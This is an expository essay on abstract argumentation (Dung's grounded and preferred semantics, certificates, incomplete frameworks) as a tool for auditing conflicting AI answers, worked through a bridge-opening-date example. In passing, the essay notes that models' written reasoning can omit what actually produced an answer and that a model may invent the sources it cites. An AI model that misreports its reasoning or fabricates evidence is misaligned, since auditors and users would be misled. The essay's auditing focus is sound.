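# Abstract argumentation as a way to audit conflicting AI outputs

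## The question, and the parts of an argument graph

Abstract argumentation is a method for working out which claims in a dispute a person may reasonably accept. It represents the dispute as a graph whose points are arguments and whose arrows are attacks between them. A fixed rule then computes, from the arrows alone, which arguments can be accepted together. Phan Minh Dung gave the theory its standard form in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), with human argument in mind. AI systems now produce disputes too, when two models contradict each other or one model contradicts itself, and someone may later have to check how a conflict was resolved. The question is whether the computed result can serve as the record for that check.

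Suppose that someone asks several AI systems when a certain bridge opened, and four outputs come back:

- (a) The bridge opened in 1932, according to a newspaper item.
- (b) The bridge opened in 1937, according to a plaque.
- (c) The newspaper item reports the start of construction.
- (d) That reading of the newspaper item is wrong.

Almost any procedure will produce a year from these conflicting outputs, whether it takes a vote, has the models debate, or trusts plaques. The problem is that an auditor who later asks why the system answered 1937 will find only the number and no record of the reasons for it.

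### Where the conflicts come from

Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, so one model can give two answers to the same question. Answers sometimes still change when the randomness is switched off and the model always takes the most probable word. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) repeated calls with this setting on a commercial hosting service for 9,600 model-question pairs, and 7.7% of the answers changed.

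Agreement between samples can mislead too. When a model had answered wrongly, a second, randomized sample from it repeated the same wrong answer 41 to 77% of the time, depending on the task. A model of similar size from a different family repeated it 19 to 44% of the time. Ten samples from one model therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent answers would. Adding a second model helps, but a majority vote is still unreliable. When three answers split two to one in favor of the model's original answer, that answer was wrong 45% of the time. Chejarla used questions with short answers (a number, an option letter, or a name), so the figures show how often answers match but not why.

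The third source of conflict is the documents. Many systems search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, which can disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates this from the case where a page contradicts what the model learned in training, and sorts the disagreements among pages by cause. The pages may give different answers that are all correct, present opposing views on a contested topic, be out of date, or be wrong. Each cause calls for a different response. On contested topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately 36.2% of the time under a plain prompt and 87.9% of the time when told the correct type of conflict.

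Models are not especially good at identifying the type of conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of current models on a benchmark of 458 search queries that experts labelled by type. The best model named the type correctly for 70% of the test queries. Only five of the 458 queries involve an outright false source, so the benchmark is a weak test of the case auditors probably worry about most.

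The type of conflict also matters in the bridge example. If trains first crossed the bridge in 1932 and cars in 1937, then (a) and (b) are both true and do not conflict. Drawing an attack between them assumes that the question has only one answer.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor who arrives after the fact has four things to ask:

1. Can an outsider recompute the result from the record?
2. Can the outsider find the step responsible for an error?
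3. Can someone contest that step, with a known effect on the result?
4. Does the record show what actually produced the model's answer?

Recomputing is the easiest to provide. Chejarla's system compares a model's answer with one or two check answers and acts only if they all agree. It records every raw output with the model, prompt, settings and time, along with the version of the comparison rule, the outcome, and the action taken. Anyone can rerun the comparison on the stored outputs and get the same decision. The models may not produce the same outputs again, so the guarantee covers only what happens after the outputs are recorded. If the comparison rule later becomes stricter, answers that once agreed may count as disagreeing. Chejarla recommends sending such cases to review and leaving the old record unchanged.

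A log of outputs lacks the structure needed to find the faulty step. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) invent an example in which an AI research agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from a baseline of 52.3. Both numbers are accurate, but they come from different versions of the test set. A reviewer who reruns the new method will confirm the 58.1 and miss the flaw in the comparison. They propose breaking the report into small claims, tying each claim to its evidence, and marking which claims depend on which. The mismatch then shows up at the claim of a 5.8-point gain, where a check that takes little effort can catch it.

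An auditor who contests step (c) should also be able to see what happens to the answer without it, so recording the objection isn't enough. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a growing demand for AI systems that people can contest, and cites earlier work that considers argumentation particularly suited to building them. In *ArgRE* (2026), for example, several AI agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software. An auditor can trace each accepted requirement back through the arguments that defend it to the quality goal it came from, but the trace is only as reliable as the attacks identified between those arguments and others.

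The last question is the hardest, and a tidy graph can hide the difficulty. The reasons a model writes down may not be why it gave its answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* cites evidence that models' written step-by-step reasoning omits factors that affected the result. Qian and Ge give the same warning about their own graphs, and add that the system under audit produces much of the record, so its output can come to look auditable without becoming more truthful. For example, the model behind (a) may have got 1932 from its training data and found the newspaper afterwards. Its argument would still be worth checking, but it would be a false account of how the model arrived at 1932, and the record could satisfy the other three questions without anyone noticing that.

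### Reasons that can lose

A newspaper item is a good reason to believe a date, but it can turn out to be no reason at all. Such reasoning is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its premises can be true and its conclusion false. New information can undermine the conclusion without showing any premise to be false. The term came into philosophy from law, where an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless, for example, one of the parties turns out to have been insane.

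In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways to defeat such an argument. Suppose someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not. His report rebuts the argument because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's report, which means it removes the reason to believe what Herbert says without giving any reason to think that all swans are white. Herbert may still be right by luck. Unlike undercutting, which runs in one direction, rebuttal runs in both, since two contradictory conclusions count against each other equally.

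In the bridge case, (a) and (b) rebut each other. Output (c) undercuts (a) because it breaks the link between the newspaper item and an opening in 1932, without quite denying that the bridge opened that year. A small bridge begun in January might open in December, but for a large one, (c) starts to look like a rebuttal too. Output (d) undercuts (c), if we read it as questioning the grounds for (c) without offering a rival account of the item.

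Someone else might draw the conflict between (c) and (d) in both directions. The retrospective *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning ... 25 years later* has a medical example with nearly the same structure. Guidelines favor one drug and a recent trial favors another. Some experts find the trial's evidence too thin and others find it sufficient, and these two opinions attack each other. Choosing the arrows means judging what people meant, which happens before any computation.

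Confusingly, "undercut" has a second meaning, an attack on a premise, which Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* traces to work from 1993. Both meanings are still in use, and in the bridge example, which one fits (c) depends on how the premise of (a) is stated. If the premise is that a newspaper item connects the bridge with 1932, (c) attacks the inference, but if it is that the item reports the opening, (c) denies the premise.

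### What Dung left out, and what remained

Pollock worked out his first formal account in 1979 and did not publish it at the time because, as he recalls in *Defeasible Reasoning*, he knew nothing of AI and did not think anyone would be interested. It reached print in the later 1980s. That system, like the others of its period, specified what an argument is made of and how one argument conflicts with another. Dung dropped both. An argument became "an abstract entity" with no interior, and an attack became a bare arrow. A single arrow can now stand for a denied premise, a denied conclusion or a broken inference, as *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) spells out. The bridge dispute shrinks to this:

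```
d ---> c ---> a <---> b
```

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. The set of (b) and (d) is conflict-free, as is the set of (b) and (c), but the set of (a) and (b) is not. Being conflict-free is a weak requirement, because such a set may not counter attacks from outside it. An argument defends another by attacking one of its attackers, as (d) defends (a) against (c). A set defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers, so a set that defends (a) must attack (b) as well as (c).

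Each argument can then be accepted, rejected or undecided, which the technical literature writes as IN, OUT and UNDEC. An argument is accepted if all its attackers are rejected or if it has none. It is rejected if at least one accepted argument attacks it, and undecided otherwise. Pollock illustrates the third status with someone in a windowless room who is told by one reliable person that it is raining and by another, equally reliable, that it is not. With no other evidence, it is sensible to form no belief about the weather.

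These conditions depend on one another, and when attacks form a cycle, more than one assignment may satisfy them. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among these assignments. A cautious rule gives the grounded extension, and every graph has exactly one. A bolder rule gives the preferred extensions, and a graph may have several.

An accepted argument is one that has survived the attacks in the graph. It may still be wrong, because the graph has no arrow for a sound objection that nobody thought to raise. The 25-years-later retrospective compares this to accepting a supreme court ruling without believing it to be right.

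This abstraction let Dung show that several systems of defeasible logic, including Pollock's, followed the same pattern, as did logic programming and parts of game theory. The paper also splits any argumentation system into two units. One generates the arguments and the attacks between them, and the other works out which arguments are acceptable. The second is a two-line logic program: an argument is acceptable unless something defeats it, and an acceptable argument defeats whatever it attacks. The first unit covers reading the newspaper item, deciding whether (c) really counts against (a), and judging whether one objection is weightier than another. The theory takes that unit's output as given. Dung expected attacks to differ in strength but left most of that to later work.

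### Uncertainty with and without numbers

An auditor may be unsure what belongs in the graph. The model behind (c) may have made up the contents of a newspaper item it never saw, in which case (c) should not be there. Or the scan may be only half legible, so the auditor can't tell whether (d) really answers (c). The simplest way to record such a doubt is to mark the argument or the arrow as possibly absent, without attaching a number. This is called qualitative uncertainty. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) allows doubt about both arguments and attacks, while *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) confines it to arguments that "may not actually belong to the system". An auditor can then ask whether the status of (a) stays the same however the doubts are resolved.

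A probability carries more information than the mark "possibly absent", which doesn't distinguish a remote doubt from a serious one. But a model's own estimate is a poor source for that probability. Chejarla had models state a confidence with each answer, and ranking answers by that confidence put a right answer above a wrong one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Using probabilities also means combining them. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the arrow from (c) to (a) is real, and the same for the arrow from (d) to (c). The chance that both are real is 49% if errors in the two judgements are independent. Otherwise it can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and there is little reason to assume independence if the model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

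Even well-founded probabilities do not settle what to accept. Pollock illustrates this with the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose. But a person who accepts that each ticket will lose ends up accepting that none will win, even though one must. Pollock's answer is to accept that each ticket will very probably lose, but not that any particular ticket will lose.

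## What grounded and preferred semantics accept

In argumentation theory, a semantics is a rule for choosing acceptable sets of arguments. Dung defined several, and an auditor would most naturally use the grounded or the preferred one. The two give different results for the bridge only after output (d) arrives. We assume for now that nobody doubts which arguments and attacks belong in the graph.

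### From conflict-free sets to extensions

Without (d), the bridge dispute has three arguments:

```
c ---> a <---> b
```

A set of arguments is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The set {b} is admissible because (b) attacks its only attacker, (a). The set {a} is not admissible because (c) attacks (a), and (a) does not attack (c). The empty set is always admissible because it has no members to defend.

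An admissible set can leave out an argument for no good reason. For example, {b} omits (c) even though nothing attacks (c). A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. Dung compares it to a confident person who believes everything he can defend.

For any set S of arguments, the characteristic function F gives F(S), the set of all arguments that S defends. A conflict-free set S is admissible if S ⊆ F(S) and complete if S = F(S). A fixed point of F is a set that F leaves unchanged, and the grounded extension is the least fixed point, the one contained in all the others. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

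| | Without (d) | With (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible sets | ∅, {b}, {c}, {b, c} | ∅, {b}, {d}, {a, d}, {b, d} |
| Complete extensions | {b, c} | {d}, {a, d}, {b, d} |
| Grounded extension | {b, c} | {d} |
| Preferred extensions | {b, c} | {a, d}, {b, d} |

Preferred extensions of one graph can differ in size. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin give an example in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a graph of five arguments with two preferred extensions, one containing a single argument and the other containing two. The single argument is a preferred extension because no other arguments can be added to it without making the set inadmissible.

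Adding arguments to a set never destroys a defense, so F(S) never shrinks as S grows. This guarantees that F has a least fixed point. If we start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly, each result contains the one before. In a finite graph this growth must stop, and the set where it stops is a fixed point. It is contained in every other fixed point E, because ∅ ⊆ E implies F(∅) ⊆ F(E) = E, and the same reasoning covers every later step.

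The result is also free of conflict. Suppose S defends both x and y, and x attacks y. Since S defends y, some member z of S attacks x. Since S also defends x, some member of S attacks z, so S already contained a conflict. The construction starts from the empty set, which has no conflicts, so no later step can introduce one.

Dung proved that every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension. The empty set is admissible, so every graph has at least one preferred extension. Sometimes the only one is the empty set itself, so even the bolder preferred semantics may accept nothing. This happens when three witnesses each accuse the next of lying, in a circle, because no witness can be defended without also accepting the witness they accuse.

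### Running the grounded algorithm

In practice nobody needs to write out F. Baroni and colleagues describe a labelling procedure that gives the same result:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then mark the remaining arguments undecided.

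Without (d), step 1 accepts (c). Step 2 rejects (a) because (c) attacks it. Step 3 accepts (b) because its only attacker, (a), has been rejected. Every argument now has a status, and the answer is 1937.

With (d) in the graph, step 1 accepts (d), the argument about how to read a newspaper, and step 2 rejects (c). The procedure then stops, because (a) and (b) attack each other and neither has been rejected. Both end up undecided, so (d) is the only accepted argument.

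Each round before the last settles at least one argument, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of arguments by more than one. A person can run the procedure on a small graph with a pencil. (Whether a language model can do so reliably is a separate matter.)

Deleting the undecided arguments before evaluating the rest can change the result. Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of Dixon, who is a Quaker and so probably a pacifist, and a pacifist would have no gun. He is also a Republican, so he is probably not a pacifist. And he lives in Chicago, which the example treats as a weaker reason to think that he has a gun. If we delete the two conflicting arguments about pacifism, nothing opposes the Chicago argument, and we conclude that Dixon has a gun. Under grounded semantics, the undecided argument that he is a pacifist still counts as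 an objection, so whether he has a gun is also undecided. Arguments that are not accepted but can still block others in this way are known as zombies. A system that discards conflicting outputs before it computes acceptance would lose this objection and wrongly conclude that Dixon has a gun.

### The last objection

An argument can recover when something defeats its attacker, which is called reinstatement. In the simple chain where (d) attacks (c) and (c) attacks (a), both semantics accept (a) again. In the full bridge graph, the recovery is only partial because (b) still attacks (a). There, (d) changes (a) from rejected to undecided under the grounded semantics and puts it in one of the two preferred extensions.

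Dung traces the idea to a saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and illustrates it with a quarrel that has the same graph as the bridge dispute without (d). Two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the other's government does not recognize his, and the second makes the same complaint. The first then calls the second's government terrorist to excuse not recognizing it, and he wins only because the exchange stops there.

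An AI system that generates its own objections can stop at any point. One more output attacking (d) would bring back (c) and (b), and with them the answer 1937. An audit record should therefore include the rule that ended the search for objections, since someone could otherwise get the answer they want by choosing when to stop.

In 2001 the philosopher John Horty objected to reinstatement with an example about Microsoft. Suppose that its employees tend to be millionaires, that new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and that new employees in department X have at least half a million. The third generalization defeats the second, which had defeated the first. Reinstatement then restores the first, so we conclude that a new employee in department X is a millionaire, although all we know about the department is that its new employees have at least half a million.

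Prakken agrees that this conclusion is wrong but attributes the error to the graph. Being new is a reason not to apply the general rule about employees, whatever department the employee is in. Once the graph includes an argument for this, the first generalization stays defeated. In other cases reinstatement seems right. Suppose John testifies that the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible than John, says that the suspect did not kill the victim. Then Al, who is more credible than Bob, says that the suspect did kill the victim. Al's testimony defeats Bob's, which leaves no undefeated argument against John's.

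The bridge case is closer to the witness case. If (d) is right, the newspaper item supports 1932 exactly as well as it did before anyone raised (c). But no calculation on the arrows could have distinguished the bridge case from the Microsoft case, because that takes someone who knows the subject well enough to see whether an arrow is missing.

### Why counting extensions does not give a probability

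With (d) included, 1932 appears in one preferred extension and 1937 in the other. This does not mean that each date has a 50% chance of being correct, as two small changes to the example show.

First, suppose that three independent plaques all give 1937. Each of the three arguments conflicts with (a) but not with one another, so they all go into the same extension. There are still two extensions, and the share for 1937 is still one half, although the evidence for it is much better.

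If there is again only one plaque, but one output reads it as May 1937 and another as October 1937, these readings conflict with each other as well as with (a). There are now three preferred extensions, two of which put the opening in 1937. The disagreement about the month has raised the share of extensions supporting that year from a half to two thirds.

The number of preferred extensions depends on how many ways the disputes can be combined. Twenty unrelated two-way disputes give 2²⁰ preferred extensions, a little over a million, without making any claim more or less likely. Craandijk and Bex (2020), in *Deep Learning for Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, generated graphs of 200 arguments with up to 900,000 extensions. Nobody will read a list that long, so a report built on preferred extensions needs a way to show only the disputes that affect the question.

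### Which result to report

The case for the grounded extension is that it commits the reader to very little. Baroni and colleagues describe it as "the position which is least questionable". Every complete extension contains it, so two people who disagree about the bridge can both accept it, provided they accept the graph. Each graph has only one grounded extension, so an auditor never has to ask how a system chose among several.

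The drawback is that it can omit the answer the user asked for. In the bridge case, it contains (d) but no year. That fairly summarizes the evidence, but a user who gets no year may reasonably question whether the graph was useful.

The preferred extensions {a, d} and {b, d} both contain (d), so the disagreement is between the newspaper and the plaque. This is probably the more useful format for an auditor, because it shows what to check next. But a system that shows only one of the extensions could mislead the auditor, since each looks like a reasoned answer on its own.

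How much the results differ depends on the graph. Craandijk and Bex generated 1,000 graphs of 25 arguments each and found that, on average, 4.8 arguments were in the grounded extension, 5.9 were in every preferred extension and 8.0 were in at least one preferred extension. Graphs drawn from real disputes may look different, but these figures give some idea of how many arguments a more cautious standard leaves out.

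Prakken argues in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* that the choice between sceptical and credulous reasoning depends on whether the question is about what is true or what to do. For example, a lecturer wants to finish a paper on Friday but has also promised to give a talk that day in a remote town. He cannot work in a car or on a bus, so he has to give up one of the two. If he has no reason to prefer one, he can pick either. This is credulous reasoning, in which an option only has to belong to at least one acceptable set.

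Then his friend Bob tells him about a train that would let him work on the way. Mary warns him of a strike on Friday, but Bob doesn't believe her. John has no reason to trust one friend over the other. Here he would be foolish to pick the answer he likes and go to the station. Whether the train runs does not depend on his choice, so he should be skeptical and plan only on what survives the dispute.

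Prakken rejects computing the facts first and the plans afterwards, because a person's aims determine which facts are worth arguing about. John would have no reason to think about railway strikes if he had not promised the talk. Prakken's method instead puts the arguments about facts and plans in one graph. It removes every argument that faces a factual objection, unless a member of the grounded extension defeats that objection. It then takes the preferred extensions of what is left.

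Suppose a town wants to celebrate the bridge's centenary. A plan for 2032 rests on (a), and a plan for 2037 rests on (b). The method removes both plans because (d) doesn't settle the conflict between the two dates. If the town can afford either to hire a historian or to search the city archive, both options remain, and it may choose either.

This seems right as long as the town can wait for an answer. A mapmaker who has to print a year tomorrow needs to know how likely each date is to be correct and how serious an error would be, and neither semantics provides that.

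### When the choice makes no difference

Grounded and preferred semantics accept the same arguments in some graphs. Dung proved that if a graph has no infinite backward chain of attacks, it has exactly one complete extension, which is also its grounded extension and its only preferred extension. A finite graph meets this condition exactly when it has no cycles, counting an argument that attacks itself as a cycle.

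The theorem also covers the stable semantics, which is stricter than the preferred semantics. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves no argument undecided. Some graphs, such as the circle of three witnesses, have no stable extension.

The labelling procedure shows why the theorem holds for finite graphs. Suppose it stops with some argument undecided. That argument has no accepted attacker, or step 2 would have rejected it. Its attackers are not all rejected, or step 3 would have accepted it. So at least one attacker is also undecided, and the same reasoning applies to that attacker. Following undecided attackers backward therefore never ends, and in a finite graph it must eventually return to an argument already visited, which makes a cycle. A finite graph without cycles therefore has no undecided arguments when the procedure stops,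 so it has only one complete extension.

An auditor can quickly check the graph for cycles, and if there are none, the choice of semantics does not affect the result. But conflicting answers such as (a) and (b) create a cycle. A designer can remove it by ranking the sources, for example by letting a plaque defeat a newspaper but not the reverse. The bridge graph then has one extension under all these semantics, {b, d}, and the answer is 1937. If the newspaper outranks the plaque, the one extension is {a, d} and the answer is 1932. The auditor should therefore examine the ranking, since it determines the answer.

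A graph with a cycle can still have a single extension. Without (d), the graph has a cycle between (a) and (b), but (c) settles the conflict from outside it. If every attack is mutual and no argument attacks itself, nothing can settle a conflict this way. Every argument then defends itself, so each belongs to some preferred extension, and the grounded extension contains only the arguments with no opponents. An auditor who graphs only contradictory answers therefore learns only which answers contradict each other. One-way objections such as (c) and (d) allow the computation to favor one side.

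Other conditions guarantee that the preferred and stable extensions are the same, even if there are several. One is that a finite graph has no odd-length cycles, which is true of the bridge. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*, find broader conditions based on paths through the graph. They look for such conditions because deciding whether the extensions are the same for an arbitrary finite graph can be very hard, harder than finding a single acceptable set.

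### Checking a result without repeating the work

An auditor doesn't have to redo a computation if the system supplies a certificate, an easily checked proof of the result. Dvořák and Dunne list finding a witness or counterexample to a claim among the tasks of computational argumentation.

The certificate for the grounded extension is a numbered list of accepted and rejected arguments. An accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its rejected attackers, or 1 if it has no attackers. A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers. In the graph without (d), (c) gets 1, (a) gets 2 and (b) gets 3. To check the list, the auditor confirms that nothing attacks (c), that (c) attacks (a), and that (b) has no attacker besides (a).

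The numbers are used to detect circular defenses. With (d) in the graph, someone might claim that (b) is in the grounded extension because it defeats (a). The number for (b) would then have to be one more than the number for (a), which would have to be one more than the number for (b), and no finite numbers satisfy both conditions. Baroni and colleagues call an admissible set strongly admissible if all its numbers are finite, and the grounded extension is the largest such set.

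An auditor needs even less to prove that an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. Any admissible set containing the argument is enough, because every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension. For (a), the set {a, d} works because (a) attacks (b) and (d) attacks (c). The auditor can verify this without knowing what else the preferred extension contains or how many other preferred extensions there are.

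Prakken describes games that give the same two proofs as debates. A proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, and they take turns until one has no legal move. In the grounded game, the proponent may not repeat an argument. With (d) in the graph, a proponent who defends (b) against (a) can answer only with (c), and loses to (d). In the preferred game, the proponent may repeat arguments, but the opponent may not repeat one within the same line of play. The proponent can now answer (a) with (b) again, which leaves the opponent with no legal move. An argument belongs to the grounded extension, or to some preferred extension, exactly when its proponent can always win the corresponding game. Readers who dislike set notation may find the record of a game easier to follow.

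One admissible set containing x is not enough to certify that x belongs to every preferred extension. That requires showing that every admissible set can be extended to an admissible set containing x. A counterexample can be simple. For instance, {b} is admissible and b attacks a, so some preferred extension contains b and excludes a.

| Question | Proof of a yes | Difficulty of deciding |
|---|---|---|
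| Is x in the grounded extension? | A numbered list, quick to check | In P |
| Is a given set the grounded extension? | Rerun the procedure and compare | In P |
| Is x in at least one preferred extension? | An admissible set containing x, quick to check | NP-complete |
| Is a given set a preferred extension? | No short proof known in general | coNP-complete |
| Is x in every preferred extension? | No short proof known in general | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

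Problems in P can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. For an NP-complete problem, every correct yes answer has a short proof, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and none exists if P and NP differ. For a coNP-complete problem, every correct no answer has a short proof. For example, a larger admissible set containing a given set proves that the given set is not preferred. Π₂ᵖ is one level higher and covers claims of the form "for every set there is another set such that". Zhang and Liu's question is complete for this class.

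These are worst cases. A graph of 20 arguments has about a million subsets, and a computer can check them all. For larger graphs, *Exploiting Parallelism for Hard Problems in Abstract Argumentation* (Cerutti, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that computes the grounded labelling first and sets aside everything it settles. The method then splits the remainder into groups of arguments that attack one another in cycles and works on several groups in parallel. Preferred semantics can therefore still be used on a modest dispute. The difficulty becomes a problem when an auditor has to trust a system's report that a claim holds in every preferred extension of a large graph.

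All these certificates depend on a complete list of attackers. If the system leaves (d) out of the record, the proof for (b) passes every check.

### Claims that hold whichever side wins

Both preferred extensions in the bridge case imply that the bridge opened in the 1930s, one because of the newspaper and the other because of the plaque. A claim that every extension supports, but through different arguments, is called a floating conclusion. Grounded semantics cannot accept this one, because neither (a) nor (b) is in the grounded extension. With preferred extensions, we can accept it if we read off the conclusions of each extension and then keep the common ones, but not if we first keep only the arguments common to all extensions and then read off their conclusions.

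Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, disputes that a good theory should accept floating conclusions. Many researchers had assumed that it should, and criticized the grounded semantics because it could not. In his example, your parents are dying and have half a million dollars each. You want to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but you will lose the deposit unless you inherit half a million. Your brother, who is extremely reliable, writes that he will inherit Father's money and you will inherit Mother's. Your sister, who is just as reliable, writes that she will inherit Mother's money and you will inherit Father's. Each letter implies that you will get half a million. Should you pay the deposit?

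Horty thinks it is at least reasonable not to, and reports that most people he asked informally were suspicious too. At least one of the siblings must be wrong, and both may be, in which case Father's money goes to your brother and Mother's to your sister. The inference to the yacht assumes that one of the extensions is correct, which a skeptic need not accept. Horty also points out that your confidence in the inheritance should probably fall when the second letter arrives, even though that letter appears to support the same conclusion as the first.

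Prakken replies that such examples contain information missing from the graph. When two witnesses contradict each other, that is a reason to doubt both. If John says that the suspect stabbed the victim and Bob says that the suspect shot the victim, a court should not conclude that the suspect is the killer. The graph should therefore include arguments that undercut each testimony. Neither testimony then supports anything, so no floating conclusion arises. In other cases, Prakken sees nothing wrong with accepting a floating conclusion. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, and has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Both nations like ice skating, and the conflict over his nationality is no reason to doubt that, so he probably likes it too.

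The reply saves the formal pattern, but the auditor still has to work out when a conflict discredits its sources. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, concede that appealing to missing information does not explain why it seems to be missing in some cases and not in others. They compare ten examples and propose to accept a floating conclusion unless there is a reason not to. One such reason is that the conflict damages the credibility of the sources, as with the siblings. The other is a plausible middle position from which the conclusion does not follow. For example, Carol works in Alexandria, Virginia, and her husband lives in nearby College Park, Maryland. Washington is between them, so she may well live in neither. By contrast, Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one city or the other. The paper sorts the examples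 based on informal questioning, mostly of academics.

The claim about the 1930s would still hold under a middle position, because any year between 1932 and 1937 is also in the 1930s. The main concern is whether the sources are credible. If (a) and (b) come from independent searches of real archives, the claim looks fairly safe. If they come from two runs of one model, they are more like the siblings' letters, and the model may have made up both the newspaper item and the plaque. The claim is accepted in every extension in both cases, so to tell them apart, an auditor needs the arguments behind the claim in each extension and the source of each argument.

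Even then, the right answer can depend on who is asking. Schuster and colleagues describe a case in which police find stolen jewelry in a man's car. He either stole it or, as he says, bought it, and buying stolen goods is also a crime. German courts can convict him of the lesser offense because he must have committed one of the two, but Dutch courts cannot convict him without evidence that shows which.

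## Acceptance when it is uncertain which arguments or attacks exist

Output (d) denies (c) without explaining why (c) misreads the newspaper item, so one reviewer may count it as an attack on (c) and another may not. Anyone who draws a single graph has to choose whether to include the attack, and an auditor who sees only that graph can't tell that there was a choice.

An incomplete argument graph leaves the choice open. Some of its arguments and attacks are certain and the rest are uncertain. Keeping or deleting each uncertain element produces an ordinary argument graph, known as a completion. In the bridge case, suppose that the only uncertain element is the attack of (d) on (c), shown here as a broken arrow:

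```
d - - > c ---> a <---> b
```

| | (d) does not attack (c) | (d) attacks (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | {b, c, d} | {d} |
| Preferred extensions | {b, c, d} | {a, d}, {b, d} |

Let A and A? be the sets of certain and uncertain arguments, and R and R? the sets of certain and uncertain attacks. A completion has a set of arguments A′ with A ⊆ A′ ⊆ A ∪ A?. It includes every attack in R between arguments in A′, and any subset of the attacks in R? between them. A completion therefore omits a certain attack if it omits either of the arguments involved.

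### Possible and necessary acceptance

An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. Under grounded semantics, (d) is necessarily accepted, while (b) and (c) are possibly but not necessarily accepted. Argument (a) is not accepted in any completion. However the reviewer reads (d), the newspaper's date at best ties with the plaque's.

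Under preferred semantics, one completion can have several extensions, which doubles the number of questions. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues (2021), in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, study all four combinations. For the bridge, the answers are:

| Is the argument in... | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some extension of some completion? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
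| some extension of every completion? | no | yes | no | yes |
| every extension of some completion? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| every extension of every completion? | no | no | no | yes |

The date 1937 is defensible whether or not (d) attacks (c), because (b) is in some preferred extension of each completion. It is the only defensible date if (d) does not attack (c), but the date is open to dispute if (d) does. An auditor with only one of the two graphs would see only one of these results. The incomplete graph shows that the result depends on whether (d) attacks (c).

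The doubt could instead be about whether (d) exists, for example because a log is damaged. The other three arguments would keep their statuses, but (d) would no longer be necessarily accepted, since one completion doesn't contain it. A record should therefore distinguish an absent argument, which nobody has answered, from a rejected one.

One way to decide which arguments and attacks are uncertain is to compare graphs from several agents. Baumeister and colleagues describe merging the graphs by keeping every argument and attack that appears in any of them. Those that appear in every graph are marked certain, and the rest uncertain. The same could be done with several AI models or several runs of one model. But "certain" would then mean only that the models or runs agreed, and runs of one model tend to repeat its mistakes.

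Sometimes a reviewer knows that two arguments conflict but not which one attacks the other. If the bridge opened once, (a) and (b) conflict, but the reviewer may not know whether one source outranks the other. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* adds a symbol for this case. The symbol allows three completions, in which (a) attacks (b), (b) attacks (a), or each attacks the other. Two separate uncertain attacks would also allow a fourth completion with no attack, in which the bridge could have opened in both years. The paper proves that adding the symbol does not change the complexity classes of the acceptance questions.

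### The cost of leaving choices open

If all the arguments definitely exist and n attacks are uncertain, there are 2ⁿ completions. Ten uncertain attacks give 1,024, which a computer can easily check one by one, but thirty give more than a billion. When some arguments are also uncertain, there can be fewer completions than 2 raised to the total number of uncertain arguments and attacks. If only (d) and its attack on (c) are uncertain, there are three completions instead of four, because the attack can't exist without (d).

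An algorithm need not list every completion, but the worst cases remain hard. Baumeister and colleagues give these complexity classes:

| Is x in... | Grounded | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| some extension of some completion? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| some extension of every completion? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| every extension of some completion? | NP-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| every extension of every completion? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

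Grounded acceptance is in P for a fixed graph, so uncertainty removes much of the computational advantage of the grounded semantics. An auditor can still check some answers quickly. A system can prove that (b) is possibly accepted by supplying the completion without the attack of (d) on (c), together with the numbered list that certifies (b) there. It can prove that (b) is not necessarily accepted by supplying the other completion. But there is no known type of short proof that works for every correct claim of necessary acceptance.

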